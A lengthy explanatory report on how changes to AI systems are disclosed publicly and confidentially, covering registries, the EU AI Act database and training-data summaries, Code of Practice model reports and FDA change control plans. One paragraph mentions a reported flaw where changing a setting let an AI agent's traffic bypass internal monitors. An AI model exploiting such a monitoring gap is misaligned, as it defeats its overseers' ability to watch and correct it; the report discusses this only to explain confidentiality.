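# Public summaries of AI system changes and confidential access for reviewers

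## Why AI changes are documented in a public and a confidential version

AI systems keep changing after release. The developer of a chatbot or a hiring tool retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, connects new tools and adjusts the safety filters. A careful developer then repeats its tests. The public usually gets the results as a short summary or a redacted report. The developer keeps the test questions, the system's answers and the internal discussion of them, though sometimes a regulator or a few outside reviewers can also see them.

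Keeping two versions is reasonable because a full test record can contain trade secrets or working instructions for causing harm. But readers of the public version must judge safety claims without the evidence behind them, and they often cannot tell whether the missing evidence would change their minds.

### What changes, and why an old test result may no longer hold

A chatbot is built around a language model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. Much of what a user experiences comes from the parts around the model. The system prompt is a standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, reports that they set the assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behavior. Filters block some requests or answers, tools let the model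 search the web or run code, and usage rules determine who may use the system and for what. A developer can change any of these without changing the weights or the product's name.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model's weights. In early March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Later that month, it shipped a feature with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one of a broader set of tests run after the complaints showed a 3% drop. The changes affected quality, not safety,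 but they meant that a test from February described a configuration most customers no longer had by the end of March.

System prompts also affect the results of safety tests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) held the test requests fixed for each of 13 models and varied only the system prompt. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones changed much less.

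An outside auditor may not learn that an AI system has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four language models act as venture investors and decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn another from the route used for testing. The fourth kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly. Facchini separates version drift, where the provider changes how it serves the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or retires the model behind the name. In both cases, nothing in the old audit result shows that it is out of date. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

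Updates do not necessarily make a system safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases and found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models and less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

Small differences need some caution, though. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a trial in which a database function from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests this may hint at an unannounced infrastructure change, but it could also be chance. Earlier work summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a single model version gave conflicting answers when asked the same thing twice in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

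A material change is one large enough to affect a system's risk or its developer's commitments. A silent change is a material change that the developer's published account does not identify.

### Four layers of disclosure

Accounts of a change come in roughly four layers, each with more detail and fewer readers than the one above it.

| Layer | What it contains | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
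| Register entry | Standard facts: provider, name, purpose, status | Customers, journalists, officials looking for the responsible company |
| Update summary | A few paragraphs on what changed and what the tests found | Customers, the press, the general public |
| Redacted report | Methods, results and reasoning, with passages removed | Outside researchers, policy staff, competitors |
| Full audit artifacts | Test prompts, transcripts, logs, scores, internal memos, the unredacted report | The developer's own staff; regulators and reviewers with permission |

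Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare a similar range of disclosure levels for outside reviews of AI companies. They warn that disclosing only that a review took place can do harm, because readers may take the developer's participation as a sign that all was well. A summary gives the findings but no means of assessing the evidence. They recommend detailed public reports, with a narrow right for the developer to redact.

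Even the bottom row of the table is incomplete. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users see behavior that never appears in controlled tests.

### Where the register came from

Governments have long kept registers of companies, medicines and chemicals, mainly to know who is responsible for a product. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools after a mayoral order in 2019. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up municipal registers, and China announced a national one in 2021.

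*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential registry for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would disclose their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities only to the government. The paper contrasted this with the public database in the European Union's draft law. Under the proposal, it would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model.

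In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, again including Hadfield, worked out the details of a registry. A model would have to be registered if, for example, its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold would be lower for models trained on, or shown to help with, dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Each entry would cover computing power, training data, security measures, test results and monitoring after release. Nearly all of this information would stay inside government. The public could look up whether a given model is registered, so that customers could obey the rule against unregistered ones. Part of the case for secrecy is that a confidential registry is quicker to enact and meets less resistance from developers.

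The proposal also requires a complete submission if a new version exceeds the best earlier member of its family by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous capability, or if it appears long after the first registration. Otherwise the developer reports only the new version's name, and twice a year it confirms or corrects the entry. This rule identifies models that have become more powerful, but it is much less effective at identifying a model of the same size whose safeguards have weakened.

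### One result at every layer

In a hypothetical case, a developer rewrites its assistant's system prompt and loosens a filter because users have complained about needless refusals. It sends the assistant the same 2,000 harmful requests before and after the change. The refusal rate falls from 98% to 95%, so the assistant now answers 100 of the requests, up from 40.

The register entry stays as it was, and stays accurate. Under the 20% rule nothing has happened.

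The update summary mentions "a small change in safety performance." This is accurate for the refusal rate, which dropped by three percentage points, but the number of failures is now two and a half times as high. A reader who cares about harmful answers needs the second comparison and can't work it out from that phrase. If real users sent a million harmful requests of the same mix, the assistant would answer 50,000 of them, up from 20,000 before the update.

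A redacted report would add the number of requests and both rates, so that anyone could do this calculation. Readers could also rule out chance, because with 2,000 requests per round, a three-point gap is about five times the standard error. The report should name the components that changed and describe the grader, which in most such tests is another language model that labels each answer. The description of the grader matters because the wording of its instructions can change the measured rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) applied 12 wordings of the grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, to the same answers. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but moved by only about two points for GPT-4.1. If the developer in the example also reworded its grader's instructions between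 the two rounds, the drop from 98% to 95% might mean very little.

A good report would include harmless requests as well. Gupta and Tanwisuth use two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for separating skill from caution. With H as the share of harmful requests refused, F as the share of harmless requests refused, and z as the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve:

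- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse

If false refusals fell from 10% to 5% in the same update, d′ would barely move, from 3.34 to 3.29, while c would rise from −0.39 to 0. The assistant would separate the two kinds of request about as well as before but refuse less often, which some readers would accept as a fair trade. If false refusals stayed at 10%, d′ would fall to 2.93, and the extra failures would come with no benefit to users. The refusal rate on harmful requests is 95% in both cases.

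Neither rate identifies the requests whose outcome changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes counting them directly:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome, refusal or answer, that each version gives to request x. In the example, if all 40 old failures remain, 60 outcomes have changed and D is 3%. If the update fixed all 40 and introduced 100 new ones, 140 outcomes have changed and D is 7%. The published rates are consistent with both cases. The paper acknowledges that D misses a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

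A reviewer needs the transcripts to judge what the system actually wrote. The 100 answers might be vague paraphrases of an encyclopedia, or 30 of them might be usable instructions for a single kind of attack. Some of the 1,900 "refusals" might open with an apology and then comply, which would put the true number of failures above 100. Transcripts can also show that a score understates a system's performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of logs from a customer-service test that found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. With those tasks removed, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

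### Why developers withhold the rest

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues list algorithm design, model size and training details among the facts a competitor could exploit. They point to the EU's chemicals rules, under which a substance's classification is public but its full composition is confidential. In the refusal example, the developer might disclose that it altered a filter but not how the filter works. Readers could then check the arithmetic but not judge whether the 95% would hold for requests outside the test.

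Security is a reason to keep confidential anything that would help an intruder. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR, an independent evaluator, found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing one setting relabeled an AI agent's traffic and routed it around the monitors. Until the company fixes such a flaw, a precise description would show people how to exploit it. But readers who don't have the description must trust that the company fixed the flaw.

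Readers lose the most when details are withheld for public safety. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that audits can reveal routes to misuse and argues that some auditors should have security clearances. The 100 failed transcripts contain both the harmful answers and the wording that produced them, so the text that is too dangerous to publish is also the best evidence of how serious the failures are.

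Personal data usually matters less to the conclusion, since a user's or an employee's name rarely affects whether a refusal rate fell. But if a developer removes whole conversations with real users, readers can't check whether the artificial test resembles actual use. Charnock and colleagues observe that clearing documents of personal data also takes staff time and can slow a review. Kirgis and colleagues think anonymization and restricted access to transcripts can solve most of the privacy problem. They would use the same measures to protect trade secrets and to keep test questions from leaking into training data and spoiling the test.

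Readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a password or an embarrassing finding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact sensitive material from outside reviews, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether a redaction is material to their conclusions. State laws in California and New York set grounds for redaction.

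### Inspection without handing over the system

Controlled access lets named people read confidential records under conditions on use, storage and publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes enforcing those conditions through nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions. However, the records only cover what the developer chose to test.

Structured access goes further by letting outsiders use or examine the system itself, under conditions, without receiving a copy. Shevlane (2022) introduced it in *Structured Access* as a way to release AI safely. His early example was GPT-3, which approved users accessed over the internet while OpenAI kept the weights. He argued that selective publication works for facts but poorly for know-how, because no amount of disclosure enables only the good uses, and nobody can take back published information. With structured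 access, the developer can close a user's account. The arrangement also suits inspection, because a researcher can send the developer an analysis program to run on the model and receive the results.

In the refusal example, a reviewer with structured access could write 500 new harmful requests and send them to both the old and new configurations. This would test the 95% figure in a way no document could. It works only if the developer has kept the old configuration running and connects the reviewer to the same new configuration that customers use.

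Shevlane concedes that the approach concentrates power in the developer's hands, and suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that, where full publication is too risky, companies give their complete methods and results to a government AI safety institute, which would write the public summary. The institute, rather than the developer, would then decide whether 100 failures instead of 40 counts as a small change.

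## The European Union's AI Act: a public database, published summaries and confidential reports

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products with a purpose, and for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside chatbots. Companies must list certain risky systems in a public database, and developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Many developers of the most powerful models have also signed a voluntary code. It commits them to sending a full risk report to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the rules on models. The public gets at most a shortened version of that report.

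### What a database entry contains

Annex III to the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, education, access to public benefits, policing and border control. Article 49 requires the provider of such a system to register it before putting it on the market. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A public authority that uses the system must also register that use. Private users do not have to, so a job applicant could look up a hiring tool but might not find out which employers use it.

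Article 71 sets up the database. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, most entries must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Annex VIII sets different fields for different types of system.

| Field | High-risk system, public section | High-risk system for policing, migration or border control | Annex III system that its provider considers not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
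| Provider, product name, intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data the system uses and how it operates | Yes | No | No |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if the system needs one | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | Dropped in 2026 |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
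| Legal ground for the exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| Summary of the reasons for the exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Dropped in 2026 |

The declaration of conformity is the provider's signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database ask providers to upload it and the instructions for use. Some biometric systems also need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved to assess products.

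The database has no field for test results. The nearest thing is the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the accuracy the provider tested for and customers can expect. A reader might learn from them that a hiring tool reached 90% on the provider's chosen measure, but would not see the test data or the applications the tool got wrong. When a public authority registers its use of a system, it adds summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

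Providers register AI systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, in national databases instead of the public one. If a company tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release, only the Commission and the national regulators can read the test's registration, unless the company agrees to make it public.

### How a change reaches the database

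Providers must keep the information in their entries "up to date" after registration, according to *Annex II*, a copy of the field list from Statewatch, a civil liberties organization. *Recital 131*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that providers should also register any substantial modification of a high-risk system. A recital explains the purpose of a law and is not binding, but Article 3, which is binding, defines "substantial modification".

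A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool planned monthly retraining from the start and documented the expected effects, it can retrain the tool every month without making a substantial modification. Later selling the same tool for deciding whom to dismiss would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

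The provider applies this test to its own product. For most uses in Annex III, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can decide without involving an outsider that a change is too small to count.

The public may learn little even from a correctly registered modification. Annex VIII has no field for what changed, why it changed or how the system performed before and after. The provider simply replaces the old information with the new. If the stated accuracy fell from 90% to 86%, someone who had saved the previous instructions for use could find the decline by comparing the two versions, but a first-time visitor would see only the 86%.

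### The closed section for police and border systems

Article 49(4) requires entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to go in a secure, non-public section of the database. Recital 131 limits access to the Commission and the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the rules for products on sale. Each authority can see only its own country's part. For these systems, the regulator is normally the data protection authority or a body with comparable independence.

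Confidential entries hold less detail than public ones. According to Springlex's copy of Article 49, they omit the fields on the data used, the operating logic and the outside assessor's certificate. They also have no instructions for use and no summaries of impact assessments. These omissions reduce what an intruder could steal from a central database, which is a reasonable concern with police systems. Secrecy toward the public doesn't explain them, because the public cannot read this section anyway. As a result, the officials with access start from little more than a product name, a purpose and a list of countries.

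Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data when they need it for their work. They can demand source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents. Under the 2026 amendments, they send their request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider if it doesn't have them. Because the public can't see the closed section of the database, it depends entirely on regulators to notice outdated entries there.

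### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

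The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but not the duty to register, which is in Section 5. On a literal reading, providers have had to register their systems since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, also lists the duty as formally applicable from that date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 and don't apply until December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to register yet.

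The Omnibus also changed the registration rules for exempt systems. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed ending registration for these systems. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the proposal failed and providers must still list them. The new law instead shortened the entry by deleting two fields from Annex VIII. These were the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk.

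The second deletion, which removes the reasons for claiming an exemption, matters more. If a company claims that its tool for sorting job applications is exempt, a journalist will still find the tool and the legal ground for the claim in the database. The company must write down its reasons and show them to a national authority on request, but it doesn't have to publish them. The amending law's explanation, in the Official Journal of the European Union, describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." Without the reasons, outsiders can identify a doubtful exemption only by working out for themselves what the tool does.

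The high-risk requirements will apply to a system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, a provider that acknowledges a significant change must meet all the high-risk obligations, including a conformity assessment, so it has a financial reason to describe the change as minor.

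### Whether the database works

A Commission website presented as the official database appears to be a prototype. Its *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page is labelled "POC," the usual abbreviation for proof of concept. The entries also look like test data. The *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems, including one called "AI_BIAS" from a company called "AI Bias Provider," and the *Deployments* page has 22 entries, including one from "HRAIS DEPLOYER1."

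Henning (2026), in the Euractiv article *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not establish the register until the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the duty to register had not been postponed with the other deadlines, so companies may have been legally required since August 2026 to use a database that is not due for another year. Until the database opens, nobody can judge how complete its entries are or how often providers update them.

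The Netherlands' older algorithm register gives some idea of what to expect. It opened in December 2022, and ministries, municipalities and other public bodies had added several hundred entries by the end of 2024. However, in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. Each entry shows when it was last changed but not what changed. Anyone can download the whole register, so researchers can save dated copies and compare them to find changes.

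The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for a longer account from public bodies, covering how a tool works, its role in decisions and the risks the body has identified. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 they and other bodies had published only 33 records, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized as slow progress. The records are on the government's website, GOV.UK, where a page can carry dated notes on its updates but shows only the current text. Readers who want an earlier version have to look for a snapshot in the national web archive. Both countries' experience suggests that a legal duty to register is not enough if nobody checks for missing systems.

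### Public summaries of training data

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, on a template from the Commission. The requirement also covers models with freely downloadable weights. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

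The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes three parts of the published summary. The first identifies the provider and the model, lists the types of data, such as text or video, and gives the size of each as a broad range. The second lists the data's sources, which can include public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from the provider's own users and synthetic data generated by other AI models. The third covers how the provider processed the data, including how it removed illegal content.

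How much the provider must disclose depends on where the data came from, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. For scraped material, the provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These disclosures are mainly for people with rights in the data. A newspaper publisher, for example, could check the list for its own site before deciding whether to complain.

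The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If the provider trains the model further on new data that affects the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a materially significant correction. Each update must be dated and include the additional data. The FAQ contains no requirement to keep the previous version online.

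This rule covers training data, so it does not apply to most of the changes that affect how a model behaves in use. The hypothetical developer that loosened its filter and let through 100 harmful requests instead of 40 would not have to change its training summary. A developer could also retrain a model on a small amount of new data to make it refuse less, and wait up to six months before adding that data to the summary. The updated summary would still not show how the training changed the refusal rate.

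The FAQ also allows one summary to cover several models if the contents of their summaries would be identical and the shared summary names each model. If a provider uses different data to build a new version on an existing model, the new summary need only describe the additional data and refer to the original summary. A reader may therefore have to read several summaries to learn what went into the current version.

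### What the August 2026 check found

The Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers over these summaries, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL reported finding 39 summaries and evaluating 38 of them. It thought another 20 models should have had a summary but did not. It left out models whose deadline is in 2027.

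The group searched for the summaries by hand and graded them against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note, using an approach from its earlier peer-reviewed paper. Most summaries received a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. The grades reflect the researchers' judgment, and the researchers describe their analysis as preliminary. The two counts can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models.

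The missing details are easier to verify than the grades. AIAL found no provider that had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated version they used. Mistral and some other companies left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Other statements were too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

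The summaries were hard to find. Simple searches failed, and the researchers found the dedicated pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Under the Commission's FAQ, providers must publish the summary in a clearly visible place on their website and include a copy wherever they distribute the model. Specialists who were looking for a particular legal document had trouble finding it, so a novelist who wants to know whether a book was used probably won't find it.

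The summaries often did not make clear which models they covered. Google published one document for a family of models, which AIAL criticized because the models differed considerably. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, and these often showed important differences. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledged that this might be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences. The public cannot check this, because it depends on how OpenAI trained the two models.

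MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which the group found a summary. Incomplete summaries are harder to detect than missing ones, which anyone who keeps a list of models can notice. AIAL could identify incomplete summaries mainly because the template specifies what each section must contain.

### Model Reports under the Code of Practice

The Act sets stricter duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

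The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonized standards can do that. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline, notes in its October 2026 update that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

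The developer first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it applies the framework and records the outcome in a Safety and Security Model Report. This report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and states conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes test results, safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must justify that.

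For each relevant test, the developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must add any transcripts that were especially important for understanding a risk, and more random samples if the AI Office asks. In the refusal example, if 5% of answers are harmful, five random samples have a 77% chance of containing none, so the Office may need to ask for more. It would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

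The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may not redact it, except where national security law requires. If the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must promptly send an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release and any effects on risks from other models. The developer does not need the Office to approve either document before releasing the model.

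The rules for updates are the strongest provision on changes in the Act's system. A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident and the discovery that an earlier test was unreliable. Before releasing a change that triggers an update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report. The AI Office gets the new version within five business days of its completion.

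The developer must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Every update includes a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed in the report and why. Researchers have measured large gaps in developers' public accounts of how they revise their frameworks, so a required changelog is valuable. But the Code requires developers to send it only to the AI Office, not to publish it.

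The trigger still depends on the developer's judgment. In the refusal example, the developer might decide that 60 additional harmful answers in 2,000 don't undermine its safety case, and then it would not have to provide an immediate update. The six-month report might reveal the change, but a developer that considers the model's tendencies unchanged could skip that report too.

The requirements for publication are weaker. A signatory must publish summarized versions of its framework and Model Reports, with updates, only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information and material whose publication would make safety or security measures less effective. A published Model Report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

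A developer doesn't have to publish a version of its report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full risk process, or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must not introduce materially different ways of causing systemic harm, and it may score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. The developer must also know of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. This exemption makes sense for minor variants, but it also means that a missing public report can have several innocent explanations, which readers can't easily distinguish from a failure to publish.

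A rewritten summary does not show where the developer removed something, as black bars in a redacted report would, and the Code does not require the developer to list the omitted topics or explain why it omitted them. For example, "The refusal rate remained high after the update" could be an acceptable high-level description of a fall from 98% to 95%. The AI Office could compare that sentence with the full report, but the public could not.

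### Who can look behind the summaries

Under Article 91, the Commission can also request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can prompt such a request if the panel shows that it needs the information. The Commission must state the purpose, legal basis and deadline of each request. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.

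Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In the refusal example, its staff could run their own test requests and ask for the 100 transcripts in which the assistant answered.

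The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, from the scientific panel or from elsewhere. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Commission decides whether to appoint them. An academic who doubts a published summary can send in evidence but has no right under the AI Act to see the full report. By contrast, the EU's law on online platforms gives vetted researchers a procedure for requesting data.

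Until 2026 these powers were limited to models, although many changes happen in the product around the model. The Omnibus partly addressed this by extending the AI Office's exclusive supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, with some exceptions. The Office's supervision also covers systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75a, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets the Office order a company to give it access to such a system and explain it. The Office can appoint outside experts and auditors here too.

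The Office can also order the company to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance. This would be particularly useful after a change, when the developer might otherwise delete the old system prompt or the first round of test results. But the Office may not learn of the change in time to prevent the deletion. Its powers are also limited to checking compliance with the Act. The Act imposes few system-level duties on providers of chatbots that are not high-risk, so lowering a chatbot's refusal rate might not breach any of them.

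The Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company has broken the rules for these systems or accepts binding commitments from the company. It must include the names of the parties, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while taking into account the need to protect confidential information. An inquiry that ends without such a decision may leave no public record, even if the Office's staff read a great deal of internal material.

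Article 78, which has applied since 2 August 2025, sets confidentiality rules for everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and appointed experts. They must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of inspections and investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it and must delete it once they no longer need it.

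The duty has a limited exception for trade secrets. Article 78 refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects disclosures made in the general public interest to reveal misconduct or illegal activity. An expert who discovers that a developer lied to the AI Office might be able to rely on this exception. If the expert finds only that a lawful summary is too favorable, the exception probably does not apply, and the expert can raise the matter with the Office but not the public.

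## Medical devices in the United States: approving AI changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale in the United States. A manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly after its review must normally apply again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months, so since 2022 US law has allowed FDA to approve planned changes together with the device. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can release those changes without going back to FDA, and the public record may show only that the manufacturer had permission to make them.

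### When a change needs a new application

Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. Most AI-enabled devices go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk can get a De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorized any that use generative AI. Its experience with planned changes therefore comes from software with a narrow task, such as reading a scan, and not from chatbots.

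The maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. For devices with premarket approval, the requirement covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all. Manufacturers record smaller changes in their own files. A predetermined change control plan covers changes that would generally need a new submission, so these changes are material almost by definition.

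FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 edition. Plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorized plan, FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded," and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

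### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it. FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes might improve accuracy by retraining on new data, make the software compatible with new equipment, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will apply the updates, and whether all customers will get the same updates or some will get local ones, which can leave two hospitals with different versions of the same product.

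The device must keep its intended use. In FDA's examples, summarized in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the maker of a tool for assessing skin lesions could use a plan to support more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to turn the tool into a product for patients.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

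- Data management: where new data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep test data separate from training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round of training.
- Performance evaluation: the study design, the measures and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- Update procedures: installation, notices to users, new labeling and monitoring after release.

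FDA recommends that manufacturers commit in the protocol to recording any failure they can't resolve and dropping the change. It also recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original, which helps catch a gradual decline. If each of five updates lowered accuracy by one percentage point, each version might look harmless compared with the one before, but the fifth would be five points less accurate than the device FDA reviewed.

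The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. It also covers interactions between the changes and their combined effect. Two changes that are safe separately might not be safe together, for example if one lets the software accept images from cheaper cameras and the other makes it more sensitive to faint marks.

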